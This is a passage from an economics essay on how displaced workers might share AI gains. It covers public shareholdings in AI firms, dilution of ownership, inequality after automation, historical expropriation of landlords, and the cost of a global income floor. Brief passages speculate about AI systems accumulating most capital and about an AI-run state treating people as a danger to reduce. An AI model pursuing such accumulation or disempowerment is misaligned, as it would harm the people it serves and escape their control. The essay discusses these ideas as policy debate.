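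Even $7 trillion is optimistic. Cameron argues that investors would pay much less for these companies once the government had taken half of each and announced that it might slow them down. He also points out that technology companies pay small dividends and prefer to reinvest, so the fund couldn't pay out 5% a year from dividends alone. It could sell shares, but it would lose votes. A fund that began with half of a company and sold 4% of its holding each year would own a third after ten years.

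This is a serious problem for Sanders, who wants income and control from the same shares. It is less serious for a fund meant only to provide income, which could steadily sell AI shares and buy other shares, as OpenAI's plan for diversified investments would allow.

### Raids, conflicts and the case for waiting

A large public fund would tempt politicians. Legislators could spend the principal on a tax cut before an election, or a president could use the fund to reward friendly companies. Sanders's bill forbids bailouts, requires the commissioners to publish their votes every quarter, and bars them from working for AI companies for five years after they leave. These rules are sensible, but a later Congress could repeal them. Individual accounts are safer because their 340 million owners would notice if politicians took money from them.

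The state would also profit from companies it is supposed to regulate. If a new safety rule lowered the value of AI companies by 10%, the $7 trillion fund would lose $700 billion, and at a 4% annual payout each American's yearly payment would fall by about $82. Opponents of the rule could tell every voter what it would cost them. Governments already face a mild form of this conflict because they tax profits, but a dividend would make it far more visible. Non-voting shares would keep officials out of company decisions but wouldn't remove the financial motive. Norway largely avoids the problem because it invests abroad and owns only a small part of each company.

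Another risk is that the fund would be concentrated in AI shares. If they fell by 60%, the payment of $820 would drop to about $330. Sanders's office replies that the companies would bear any losses. This is true in that the government wouldn't have paid for the shares, but people who relied on the dividend would lose income. A better reply is that if AI shares fell, it would probably be because AI had disappointed, in which case fewer people would need support.

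That reply fails if AI displaces workers without making AI companies very profitable. Fierce competition could pass the gains to customers, or the profits could go to landowners and power companies. The assessor would then be out of work while the fund meant to help her did badly. Including chips, data centres and robots, as Sanders does, reduces this risk, and owning a slice of the whole economy reduces it further.

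Some people would rather wait before taking half of the companies' shares, because employment has held up so far, nobody knows which companies will win, and taking the shares could discourage investment that would benefit everyone. Bores replies that it will be politically too late to act once a few companies are extraordinarily rich and workers have been displaced. The commitment problem supports acting early, but it doesn't follow that the government must take half of the shares now. Warrants let the public wait for evidence without giving up its claim, although officials would still have to resist selling the warrants back cheaply.

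### Which arrangement suits which fear

| Main fear | Most suitable arrangement | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A later government stops paying | Assets in people's own names, with limits on early sale | Some people will be forced to sell |
| AI companies become too powerful to tax | Shares or warrants obtained now | The state may protect companies it partly owns |
| AI shares turn out to be a bubble | A diversified fund, or a benefit paid from ordinary taxes | Smaller gains if AI succeeds |
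| Jobs disappear before output grows | A statutory benefit with an automatic trigger | A majority can repeal it |
| Officials misuse a public fund | Individual accounts, or shares without votes | Less public control over AI |

Someone with several of these fears would want more than one arrangement, and the arrangements needn't all start at once. The assessor needs a benefit in the first year, when a new fund could pay her only a little. Shares acquired today would matter more to someone who is now eight, provided nobody sells or confiscates them in the meantime.

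## Check whether people would keep their share of AI capital

Shares that a government puts in an eight-year-old's name today will support her at 48 only if she still owns them and they still earn enough to live on. Most people own very little of the capital that the optimists expect them to live off when wages disappear. Even large owners can end up with a smaller share of all capital without anybody taking anything from them.

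### Who owns American stock

American households held $56.4 trillion of stock and mutual funds in the third quarter of 2025, according to the Federal Reserve's *Households; Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares; Asset, Level* (2026). The top 1% held $28.3 trillion and the next 9% held $20.9 trillion, according to the Federal Reserve's series for each group, so the richest tenth held about 87%. The bottom half held 1.1%, according to the Federal Reserve's *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares* (2026). If households are of average size, these holdings come to around $3,600 per person in the bottom half and $8.3 million per person in the top 1%.

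These figures leave out the shares that pension funds hold for workers. The bottom half has a larger share of the money in defined-contribution pensions such as 401(k) plans, at 5.2%, according to the Federal Reserve's *Share of Defined Contribution Pension Entitlements Held by the Bottom 50%* (2026). Savers in these plans get whatever their investments earn, but a traditional pension promises a set income, so a retired assessor whose pension fund did very well out of AI shares might get nothing extra.

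When the stock market rises, most of the gain goes to people who already own a lot of stock. Between March and September 2025, household stockholdings grew by $9.7 trillion, and $5.0 trillion of that went to the top 1%. If everyone in the bottom half sold their shares to richer Americans, people as a whole would still own as much of the stock market as before. So the claim that humans will own the capital could be true even if half the population owned none.

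If the assessor spent 4% of her savings a year, she would need $500,000 to live on a $20,000 floor and $1.5 million to match her old salary.

### A larger fortune and a smaller share

Even someone with $500,000 can lose ground. An owner's share of all wealth shrinks whenever her own wealth grows more slowly than the total. If total wealth grows as fast as the economy:

share after *t* years = starting share × ((1 + return − spending) ÷ (1 + growth))^*t*

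Suppose owners earn 10% of their wealth each year and spend 4% of it, while the economy grows by 10%. After 30 years, their wealth has grown by a factor of 5.7 (1.06^30) and the economy by a factor of 17.4 (1.10^30). They are far richer, but their share has fallen to a third of what it was.

| Yearly return | Yearly spending | Wealth after 30 years | Share compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
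| 10% | Nothing | 17.4 times larger | 100% |
| 10% | 2% | 10.1 times | 58% |
| 10% | 4% | 5.7 times | 33% |
| 10% | 8% | 1.8 times | 10% |
| 7% | 4% | 2.4 times | 14% |
| 14% | 4% | 17.4 times | 100% |

People don't usually spend a fixed percentage of their wealth, though. Groceries and rent cost about the same whatever someone has in the bank, so people with less wealth have to spend a larger fraction of it. In the next table, four people each earn a 10% return and spend $20,000 a year, after inflation.

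| Savings at the start | Savings after 30 years | Share compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| $150,000 | Nothing left after 15 years | Zero |
| $200,000 | $200,000 | 6% |
| $500,000 | $5.4 million | 62% |
| $5 million | $84 million | 96% |

An assessor who starts with $150,000 would run out of money at 63, while one who starts with $200,000 could go on indefinitely. Anyone setting capital grants for people with no other income should therefore worry more about whether each grant is large enough to last than about the average grant.

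Differences in returns also compound. If the richest tenth earned 12% a year and everyone else 10%, with both groups spending 4% of their holdings a year, the bottom nine-tenths would see their share of stock fall from 13% to about 8% in 30 years. Or suppose AI systems owned 1% of all capital and reinvested everything they earned, while people still earned 10% and spent 4%. AI systems would own half of all capital after 124 years if they also earned 10%, after 83 years at 12%, and after 37 years at 20%. Ian Turner raised this worry in his exchange with Matthew Barnett under Kulveit's post, asking whether AI systems would end up with all the capital if they managed it better than people do.

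*Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that owners lose ground even if they save everything, because newcomers create some of the new wealth. It says the original owners' share shrinks geometrically even if newcomers get just 1% of the value in each round of growth. This is true, but how fast it shrinks depends heavily on how much newcomers get. Suppose total wealth doubles in each round. If newcomers get 1% of the new wealth, the original owners still have 95% of the total after ten doublings. If newcomers get half, the original owners have about 6%. The essay says newcomers probably got at least half in the industrial revolution.

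One reason for such a leak is that owners struggle to price something new. A landlord in 1800 knew what a field was worth to a farmer and could charge nearly that much in rent. He had little idea what it was worth to someone planning a cotton mill, so the mill owner could keep most of the extra value. Diversifying doesn't fully solve this, because index funds hold established companies, and much of the growth may come from companies too new to be in any index.

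In the comments, one reader replies that people wouldn't have this disadvantage if their AI systems worked faithfully for them, as if the aristocrats had entered the industrial revolution with their own loyal industrialists. That seems right for someone who owns enough to invest. Current law doesn't let AI systems own property. If that never changes, the newcomers will be human founders and executives, and most people's share will fall even though humanity's stays at 100%.

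### What dilution does to comfort and influence

Dilution can leave people more comfortable but less powerful. An owner with 5.7 times her original wealth can buy 5.7 times as much of anything whose price hasn't changed. But if the price of land has risen with the economy, her fortune buys only a third as much land as it did at the start. The same is true of other things people get by outspending one another, such as a controlling stake in a company or the attention of legislators.

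The LessWrong essay predicts that people will live much better during the transition than they do now, even as their share of the economy falls towards zero. It also predicts that owners will lose control earlier than their share alone would suggest, because managers know far more about a company than its shareholders do, and AI managers would know even more.

### Trammell and Patel on inequality after full automation

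In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) consider how capital would be divided among people once work no longer earns much. They start from Thomas Piketty's argument that inequality tends to grow because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think he was wrong about the past. When the rich built up more capital, there weren't enough workers to run all the machines, so each machine became less useful, returns fell and wages rose. But if machines can run other machines, extra capital stays useful and this correction stops working.

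Economists often measure inequality with the *Gini coefficient*, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put it at 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and well over 0.9 for publicly traded stock. If all income came from capital and everyone held the same mix of assets, income would become as unequal as wealth. Trammell and Patel expect income to become even more unequal, because people hold very different assets. Housing makes up about half of what the poorer half of Americans own, and an ordinary house doesn't help build robots or run data centres.

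They suggest that the Gini coefficient might settle at around 0.95 even if everyone paid the same tax rate, saved the same fraction and earned the same return. The highest income Gini recorded for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. If the rich also saved more and earned higher returns, inequality could keep rising with no obvious limit.

The rich may earn more because they can invest in companies before ordinary savers can. Private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%, and much of AI's early growth has been in such firms. If Anthropic and OpenAI sell shares to the public as planned, ordinary savers will be able to invest in two of the largest, but early investors will already have made very large gains.

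Most people who build up wealth today start by saving part of their pay. A graduate who never earns a wage can't do this, so what she owns will depend on what her parents leave her or what the state gives her. If she or her parents spend the money, she will have no salary to rebuild it with.

Trammell and Patel would therefore tax large fortunes and large inheritances heavily and top up small inheritances. They also suggest a minimum spending rule for the rich, like the one that makes American foundations pay out 5% of their assets a year. Under the formula above, a family that had to spend 5% of its fortune every year would keep only about a quarter of its original share after 30 years, assuming a 10% return and 10% growth.

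The economist Brian Albrecht thinks they assume too extreme an outcome. In Economic Forces' *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), he argues that labour's share of income can reach zero only if machines become perfect substitutes for people at every task, or if capital keeps growing faster than labour without limit. The second requires returns that stay high forever, because investors need to recover the machines' loss of value and be compensated for waiting to spend their money. If AI hardware loses 30% of its value a year and savers want a 3% return on top, new machines have to earn 33% a year, however many already exist. If returns fall below that, capital stops accumulating, perhaps when it earns 70% or 80% of income, and people still earn wages.

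Albrecht also thinks a tax on capital would hurt workers during the transition. If savers insist on the same return after tax, they will fund fewer machines until returns rise enough to cover the tax. With fewer machines, each worker produces and earns less. This is a good objection while the assessor still earns a wage, but it is much weaker once she doesn't. Even then, the tax would still slow growth.

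A commenter under the essay, who helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*, has a different criticism. The commenter thinks AI systems will end up owning the capital, so how the descendants of today's rich would divide it hardly matters. The commenter also rejects Trammell and Patel's suggestion that people could keep a say in politics because they would still be able to cause great destruction, and argues that a state that runs on machines has little to fear from engineered viruses, which kill people. Such a state might even see a large human population as a danger to be reduced.

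### Living as a retiree under shared law

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, made the classic case that people would keep their property in *Prefer Law to Values* (2009). He compares the future to a foreign country the reader might retire to. A sensible retiree would want low prices, some people she liked, and a legal system that protected her savings from thieves. She wouldn't look for a country of weak or stupid people, or study surveys of what the locals value. Hanson thinks people should judge a world of far more capable robots in the same way. People would have no skills that anyone needed, but the robots would be so productive that people's savings should buy them a "comfortable if not central place" in that world.

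His argument depends on the robots using the same law among themselves as with people. Suppose the assessor owns ten shares in a company and an AI system owns ten million. If a court let the company cancel her shares, the AI system's shares would be less safe too, so the AI system has a selfish reason to defend her, whether or not it likes her.

Barnett argues that anybody could lose everything if the rest of humanity combined against them, yet hardly anyone worries about this because the law protects them. He thinks similar laws could protect people and their property from AI systems that are collectively much stronger. Turner replied that dolphins and chimpanzees could never have set up a legal system that kept humans out of their habitat.

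Barnett's comparison is reassuring about the present, but the people who protect weak people today are mostly similar to them. For example, a police officer who guards a pensioner's house expects to become a pensioner himself. AI systems would not have that reason to enforce the law, but they might still do so because their makers trained them to or because they rely on the law themselves.

### How idle owners lose their property

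Someone who contributes nothing but ownership of an asset relies on other people, or on machines, to honour that ownership. Mohseni therefore counts Hanson's proposal among the hopes that fail once people have lost their leverage. Others can take such owners' assets without openly stealing them, in at least three ways that can all be legal.

- A government can tax them. A yearly tax of 4% of wealth does the same to an owner's share as spending another 4%.
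- It can let inflation reduce what it owes them, as happened to the samurai who held bonds.
- Managers can move the value elsewhere. An AI company's executives might sell its best model to a new firm that they control, at a price that looks fair to shareholders who can't judge what the model is worth.

Hanson's shared law gives some protection against all three, because each would also hurt powerful owners if it applied to everyone. The danger is a rule that applies only to weak owners. For example, a legislature could tax shares whose owners do no work for the company, or managers could buy out large shareholders on good terms and leave the rest with a firm stripped of its assets.

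### British peers and Japanese landlords

Both sides cite the British aristocracy, and there is now good evidence of what happened to its wealth. In *Trajectories of Aristocratic Wealth, 1858–2018* (2022), Bond and Morton study hereditary peers using the available probate records, which show what people owned when they died. They find that peers did not become poorer, either in real terms or relative to other people, when farm prices collapsed in the late nineteenth century. Serious decline began only with the Second World War, although the wealth of some very rich businessmen who had recently become peers probably hid an earlier fall among the older families.

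Peers' wealth began to recover in the 1980s and has since returned to its Victorian level in real terms, but not relative to the rest of the country. This is the pattern the dilution formula describes. Bond and Morton estimate that even at the low point, the average peer inherited enough never to need a job, and that the median estate was worth more than £1 million in 2018 prices in every decade. The records understate what the families had, because they omit trusts and gifts made during life.

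The new business peers started out richer than the landed families but lost more, until there was little difference in wealth between the two groups. Bond and Morton conclude that the political and tax climate after the war, which hit rich people in general, was probably the cause, rather than any weakness particular to aristocrats. The top rate of inheritance tax rose from 8% in 1894 to 80% by 1950. A fortune taxed at 80% at one death had to grow fivefold before the next to regain its original size.

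In 1909 the House of Lords rejected a budget that would have taxed land, and in 1911 it lost the power to block tax laws. The heaviest taxes came decades later, when peers could no longer stop them. The peers stayed comfortable after losing power, as Barnett says, but they also lost much of their wealth to these taxes.

The surviving British peers were luckier than many other owners. A commenter on the LessWrong essay points out that we notice the royal families who kept their money and forget the others. Russia's new government abolished landlords' ownership in 1917 without compensation. A study of the surviving British peers leaves out such cases, so we can't use it to estimate how often idle owners lose everything.

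Japan's landlords lost their land under a functioning legal system. In 1946, during the American occupation, Japan's parliament passed a law that forced absentee landlords to sell all the farmland they rented out. Landlords who lived nearby could keep about a hectare of their rented land in most of the country. The government bought roughly a third of Japan's farmland and sold it to the tenants. It paid the landlords largely in bonds, at prices based on 1945 values, and very high inflation then wiped out most of the payment's value. Landlords argued that the price broke the new constitution's promise of just compensation, but the Supreme Court ruled against them in 1953.

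Japan's defeat in the war made such a law much easier to pass, so the contrast with Britain is limited evidence. But it suggests that Hanson's shared law would fail to protect people whose assets can be singled out. British peers owned the same kinds of assets as bankers and manufacturers, so it was hard to take everything from the peers alone. The Japanese law could single out what landlords owned, and it treated them worst when they lived far away and did no farming. The assessor would probably be safer with ordinary shares in many companies, of the same class that founders and other powerful investors hold, than with a special kind that only displaced people own.

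## Count the people the vote and the welfare state do not cover

The claims assessor lives in a democracy with a welfare state, and her government can tax both the insurer and the company that built the AI system. Few people in the world have all of these advantages, and someone who does the same job from Manila may have none of them.

### How many people have a vote and a benefit

Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Democracy Report 2026* that 26% of the world's people live in democracies, down from 50% in 2005. They work with V-Dem, a Swedish institute that asks thousands of experts to rate countries. To count as an electoral democracy, a country needs free and fair elections, universal suffrage, and enough freedom of speech and association for parties to compete. About 19% of people live in countries that meet only this standard, and another 7% live in liberal democracies,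 where courts and legislatures also keep the government in check. The United States dropped out of the liberal group in 2025, although its elections have not deteriorated so far.

The 26% depends heavily on how India is classified. V-Dem calls it an electoral autocracy, meaning that it holds elections but they fall short of democratic standards. The Economist Intelligence Unit calls it a flawed democracy. Counting India as a democracy would raise the share to about 44%, which is still a minority.

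The UN Statistics Division's *The Sustainable Development Goals Extended Report 2026* (2026) reports that 52.4% of the world's people had at least one social protection benefit in 2023, up from 42.8% in 2015. Coverage grew while democracy shrank, which gives some support to the hope that governments will look after people who can't vote them out.

But Our World in Data's *Share covered by at least one social protection benefit* (2026) counts people as covered if they receive just one cash benefit of any kind or pay into just one scheme. A worker in Manila who pays into the Philippine social security system counts, but if she loses her job, the system pays half of her insured salary for at most two months. Worldwide, only 16.7% of unemployed people have any unemployment protection.

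The International Labour Organization (ILO), a UN agency, says that 3.8 billion people have no social protection, as Global Issues' *Half the world lacks social protection amid climate crisis, ILO warns* (2024) reports. The World Bank's *State of Social Protection Report 2025 (Summary)* (2025) gives a much lower figure of 1.6 billion people without access in low- and middle-income countries, plus another 400 million whose benefits are too small to help much. Much of the difference probably comes from how they count families. If a grandmother with a pension lives with five relatives, the World Bank counts all six people as covered, while the ILO counts only her unless the others have benefits of their own.

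### A job in Manila and a profit in America

Nearly all the leading AI companies are American or Chinese. In 2025, the research group Epoch AI estimated that the United States had about three-quarters of the computing power in the large AI clusters the group could identify, and China about 15%. The United States has only about 4% of the world's population. China has far more people, but they can't vote their government out.

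Suppose the insurer that used to employ the assessor also pays a contractor for a claims processor in Manila, who earns $6,000 a year. An AI system now does her work for $1,800. The insurer's saving and the AI company's fee both stay in the United States. The Philippine government loses the tax on her wages and the contractor's profit, and has no new income to tax.

Her position is worse than that of the assessor in Lisbon. The Portuguese insurer paid a licence fee that Portugal could tax before the money left the country. The Philippines has no such payment to tax, because the insurer, its customers and the AI company are all American. A Philippine consumption tax wouldn't reach any of them either. Bastani and colleagues found foreign ownership very damaging to public budgets, but even then the machines stayed in the country that had lost the wages, and its government could tax them.

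The processor can vote, but V-Dem classes the Philippines as an electoral autocracy. The vote of a worker in Nairobi who labels images to train AI systems counts for somewhat more, since V-Dem classes Kenya as narrowly democratic. Even perfect elections in both countries wouldn't solve the problem, because neither government can tax the profits. In the five-voter example, the processor would be a sixth person who loses her income but can't vote on the tax rate, so her loss wouldn't change it.

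### The price of a world floor

The World Bank's extreme poverty line is $3.00 a day per person in 2021 prices. The Bank's *Why an extreme poverty line is still needed* converts this to $675 a month for a family of six in 2026 prices, or $1,350 a year per person. These figures are in American prices, and most things cost less in poor countries. If local prices average 40% of American ones, which is probably too high for countries such as India, a donor would spend $540 a year to give one person the equivalent of $1,350.

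Paying that to everyone the ILO counts as uncovered would cost:

3.8 billion people × $540 = about $2.1 trillion a year

The economies that produce most AI could afford this. Kovalenko's *World's largest economies in 2026 ranked by GDP* gives International Monetary Fund (IMF) projections of $31.8 trillion in GDP for the United States and $20.7 trillion for China, a total of $52.5 trillion. After ten years of 10% annual growth, the total would be about $136 trillion. The table keeps the payments and the number of recipients fixed.

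| Payment | Yearly cost | Share of American and Chinese GDP now | After ten years of 10% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3.00 line, for the ILO's 3.8 billion people | $2.1 trillion | 3.9% | 1.5% |
| $3.00 line, for the World Bank's 1.6 billion | $0.9 trillion | 1.6% | 0.6% |
| World Bank's higher line of $8.30, for 3.8 billion | $5.7 trillion | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Targeted transfers that roughly end extreme poverty | $0.35 trillion | 0.7% | 0.3% |

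The last row comes from *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* (2026), which estimates what a real programme would have to spend. If officials knew exactly how far each household fell below the poverty line, raising everyone to it would cost 0.08% of world GDP. But they lack direct figures for almost all households in these countries, so they have to estimate who is poor, and some of the money goes to the wrong people or in the wrong amounts. This raises the cost to 0.28%, or about $350 billion a year. The paper uses an older, lower poverty line, so reaching today's line would cost more.

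Rapid growth matters less for a world floor than it did for the assessor's $20,000 floor, because a world floor is already fairly cheap. If both economies grew by only 2.1% a year, the rate the IMF projected for the United States in 2026 according to Fortune (2025), the first row would still fall to 3.2% after ten years. The world floor is cheap mainly because it is so low. The Manila processor would get less than a tenth of her old salary from it.

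Poor countries can't pay for this themselves. Cattaneo, Schwarzer and colleagues estimated that 133 low- and middle-income countries would have to spend an additional 3.3% of their GDP, or about $1.4 trillion a year, to give everyone a basic level of social protection, including essential health care. The low-income countries in that group would have to spend an additional 52.3% of their GDP.

### What donors give

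Foreign aid gives some idea of what governments will pay to people who can't vote for them. In 2025 the main group of donor countries gave $174.3 billion, or 0.26% of their national income, according to the OECD (2026). After inflation, that was 23.1% less than in 2024, the largest yearly fall on record. The full amount would have paid for about one month of the $2.1 trillion floor.

The OECD's *ODA projections for 2026 and the near-term* (2026) forecasts that aid will fall another 6.9% in 2026, to 0.23% of donors' national income, and to 0.21% by 2028. The poorest countries are losing the most. Direct aid from governments to sub-Saharan Africa fell by 26.3% in 2025 and is projected to fall by a further 11.6% in 2026. The United States accounted for 70% of the total fall in aid in 2025. It now gives 0.09% of its national income, the smallest share among the donors in the group, according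 to the German broadcaster DW.

Donors' economies have not shrunk. If donors had kept aid at its 2025 share of income, it would have risen by 1.4% in 2026. So these cuts are strong evidence that being able to pay does little by itself to make governments pay. Aid budgets also depend on what donors want. Aid to Ukraine rose from $1 billion in 2021 to $18.6 billion in 2023, when a Russian victory would have threatened many of the donors too.

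After ten years of 10% growth, the United States and China could nearly fund the targeted transfers in the table by each giving 0.23% of GDP, about $313 billion in total. That is no larger a share than donors give now, but the United States gives less than half that share, and governments spend much of their aid on things other than cash for the poorest. An AI boom might ease the budget pressures that donors blame for the aid cuts, though it would also give them new things to spend money on at home.

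### Agreements to share the gains across borders

The windfall clause is the most ambitious proposal, since O'Keefe and colleagues meant it to benefit the whole world. But the processor couldn't sue for her share, because she has no contract with the company. A foundation outside the United States could sign the contract for people like her and require disputes to go to international arbitration. More than 170 countries have joined a 1958 convention under which their courts enforce such rulings, so the foundation could pursue the company's assets in many countries. If nearly all of those assets were in the United States, the foundation would still need American courts to enforce the ruling.

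A tax treaty could send more money and rely less on goodwill. In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed in principle to let governments tax part of the profits of the largest multinationals according to where their customers are. The plan covers a quarter of any profit above 10% of sales. If an AI company made a profit of $40 billion on sales of $100 billion, its excess profit would be $30 billion, and the countries where its customers live could tax $7.5 billion of that. If the Philippines accounted for 1% of sales and taxed its share at 25%, it would collect about $19 million.

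That is a small sum even for one company, and the treaty does not take into account where jobs were lost. Its rules for taking effect also give the United States an effective veto, because so many of the companies are based there. President Trump disowned the deal in January 2025. Countries are negotiating a separate tax convention at the United Nations, but the United States left those talks in February 2025.

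Governments can tax local sales of foreign digital services without a treaty, and the Philippines began charging VAT on them in 2025. But taxes aimed at American technology companies can provoke retaliation. Canada dropped its digital services tax in June 2025 after Trump broke off trade talks over it. Kenya is much poorer than Canada and could hardly expect to resist that pressure alone.

The processor's own government could also act while American companies still need her. Suppose the contractor charges the insurer $20,000 a year for her work, and the law requires the contractor to put 2% of that, $400, into shares in her name each year. At a 10% return, she would have about $6,400 after ten years, slightly more than a year's pay. No foreign legislature would have to consent, but the requirement would make her work more expensive and give the insurer a little more reason to automate. The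 shares would be safer if she held them through several countries, since a foreign government can freeze assets within its reach. The United States froze about $7 billion of Afghanistan's central bank reserves in 2021.

### What could reach poor countries without a transfer

Cheap technology can help poor people even if nobody sets out to compensate them. Tavneet Suri and William Jack found in 2016 that M-Pesa, a service for sending money by mobile phone, had lifted about 2% of Kenyan households out of poverty. AI could do more. OpenAI and Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi, reported in 2025 that clinicians made 16% fewer diagnostic errors when an AI system checked their decisions. OpenAI has an interest in this result, but the claim is plausible. Anyone can also run many good models without paying the company that made them.

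Growth has also done far more than aid to reduce poverty. The share of people below the extreme poverty line fell from 43% in 1990 to about 10% today, mostly because countries such as China and India grew richer.

However, the incomes of the poorest tenth grew by only 0.1% a year over the past decade, according to the World Bank. The Bank's *The extreme poor are being left behind in a growing world* adds that global consumption has risen by 70% since 1990, while people in extreme poverty have seen little improvement. Part of that contrast arises because people whose consumption rises enough are no longer counted as extremely poor.

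A more serious worry is that growth has reached poor people largely through their work. The World Bank's *Poverty, Prosperity, and Planet Report* (2026) finds that nearly all poor households have only one productive asset, their own skills and labour. Countries escaped poverty largely by selling that labour to the rest of the world, first in factories and then in call centres. If AI and robots make it worth much less, a free medical opinion will still help the processor, but it won't pay for her food.

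Some poor countries have something other than labour to bargain with. Congo mines about 70% of the world's cobalt, and the price more than doubled within months after it suspended exports in February 2025. Kenya has geothermal energy that could run data centres, and a data centre that depends on it can't easily move to avoid a tax. India could make access to its huge market conditional on local investment. This leverage could last longer than workers' leverage, because machines also need metal and power. It is strongest where a country has few rivals.

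But governments hold the leverage. Congo has earned money from minerals for decades, and most of its people still live below the World Bank's poverty line. The Philippines is one of the world's largest nickel producers, so it might get a good price from companies building robots and batteries. The processor would benefit only if her government shared the money with her.
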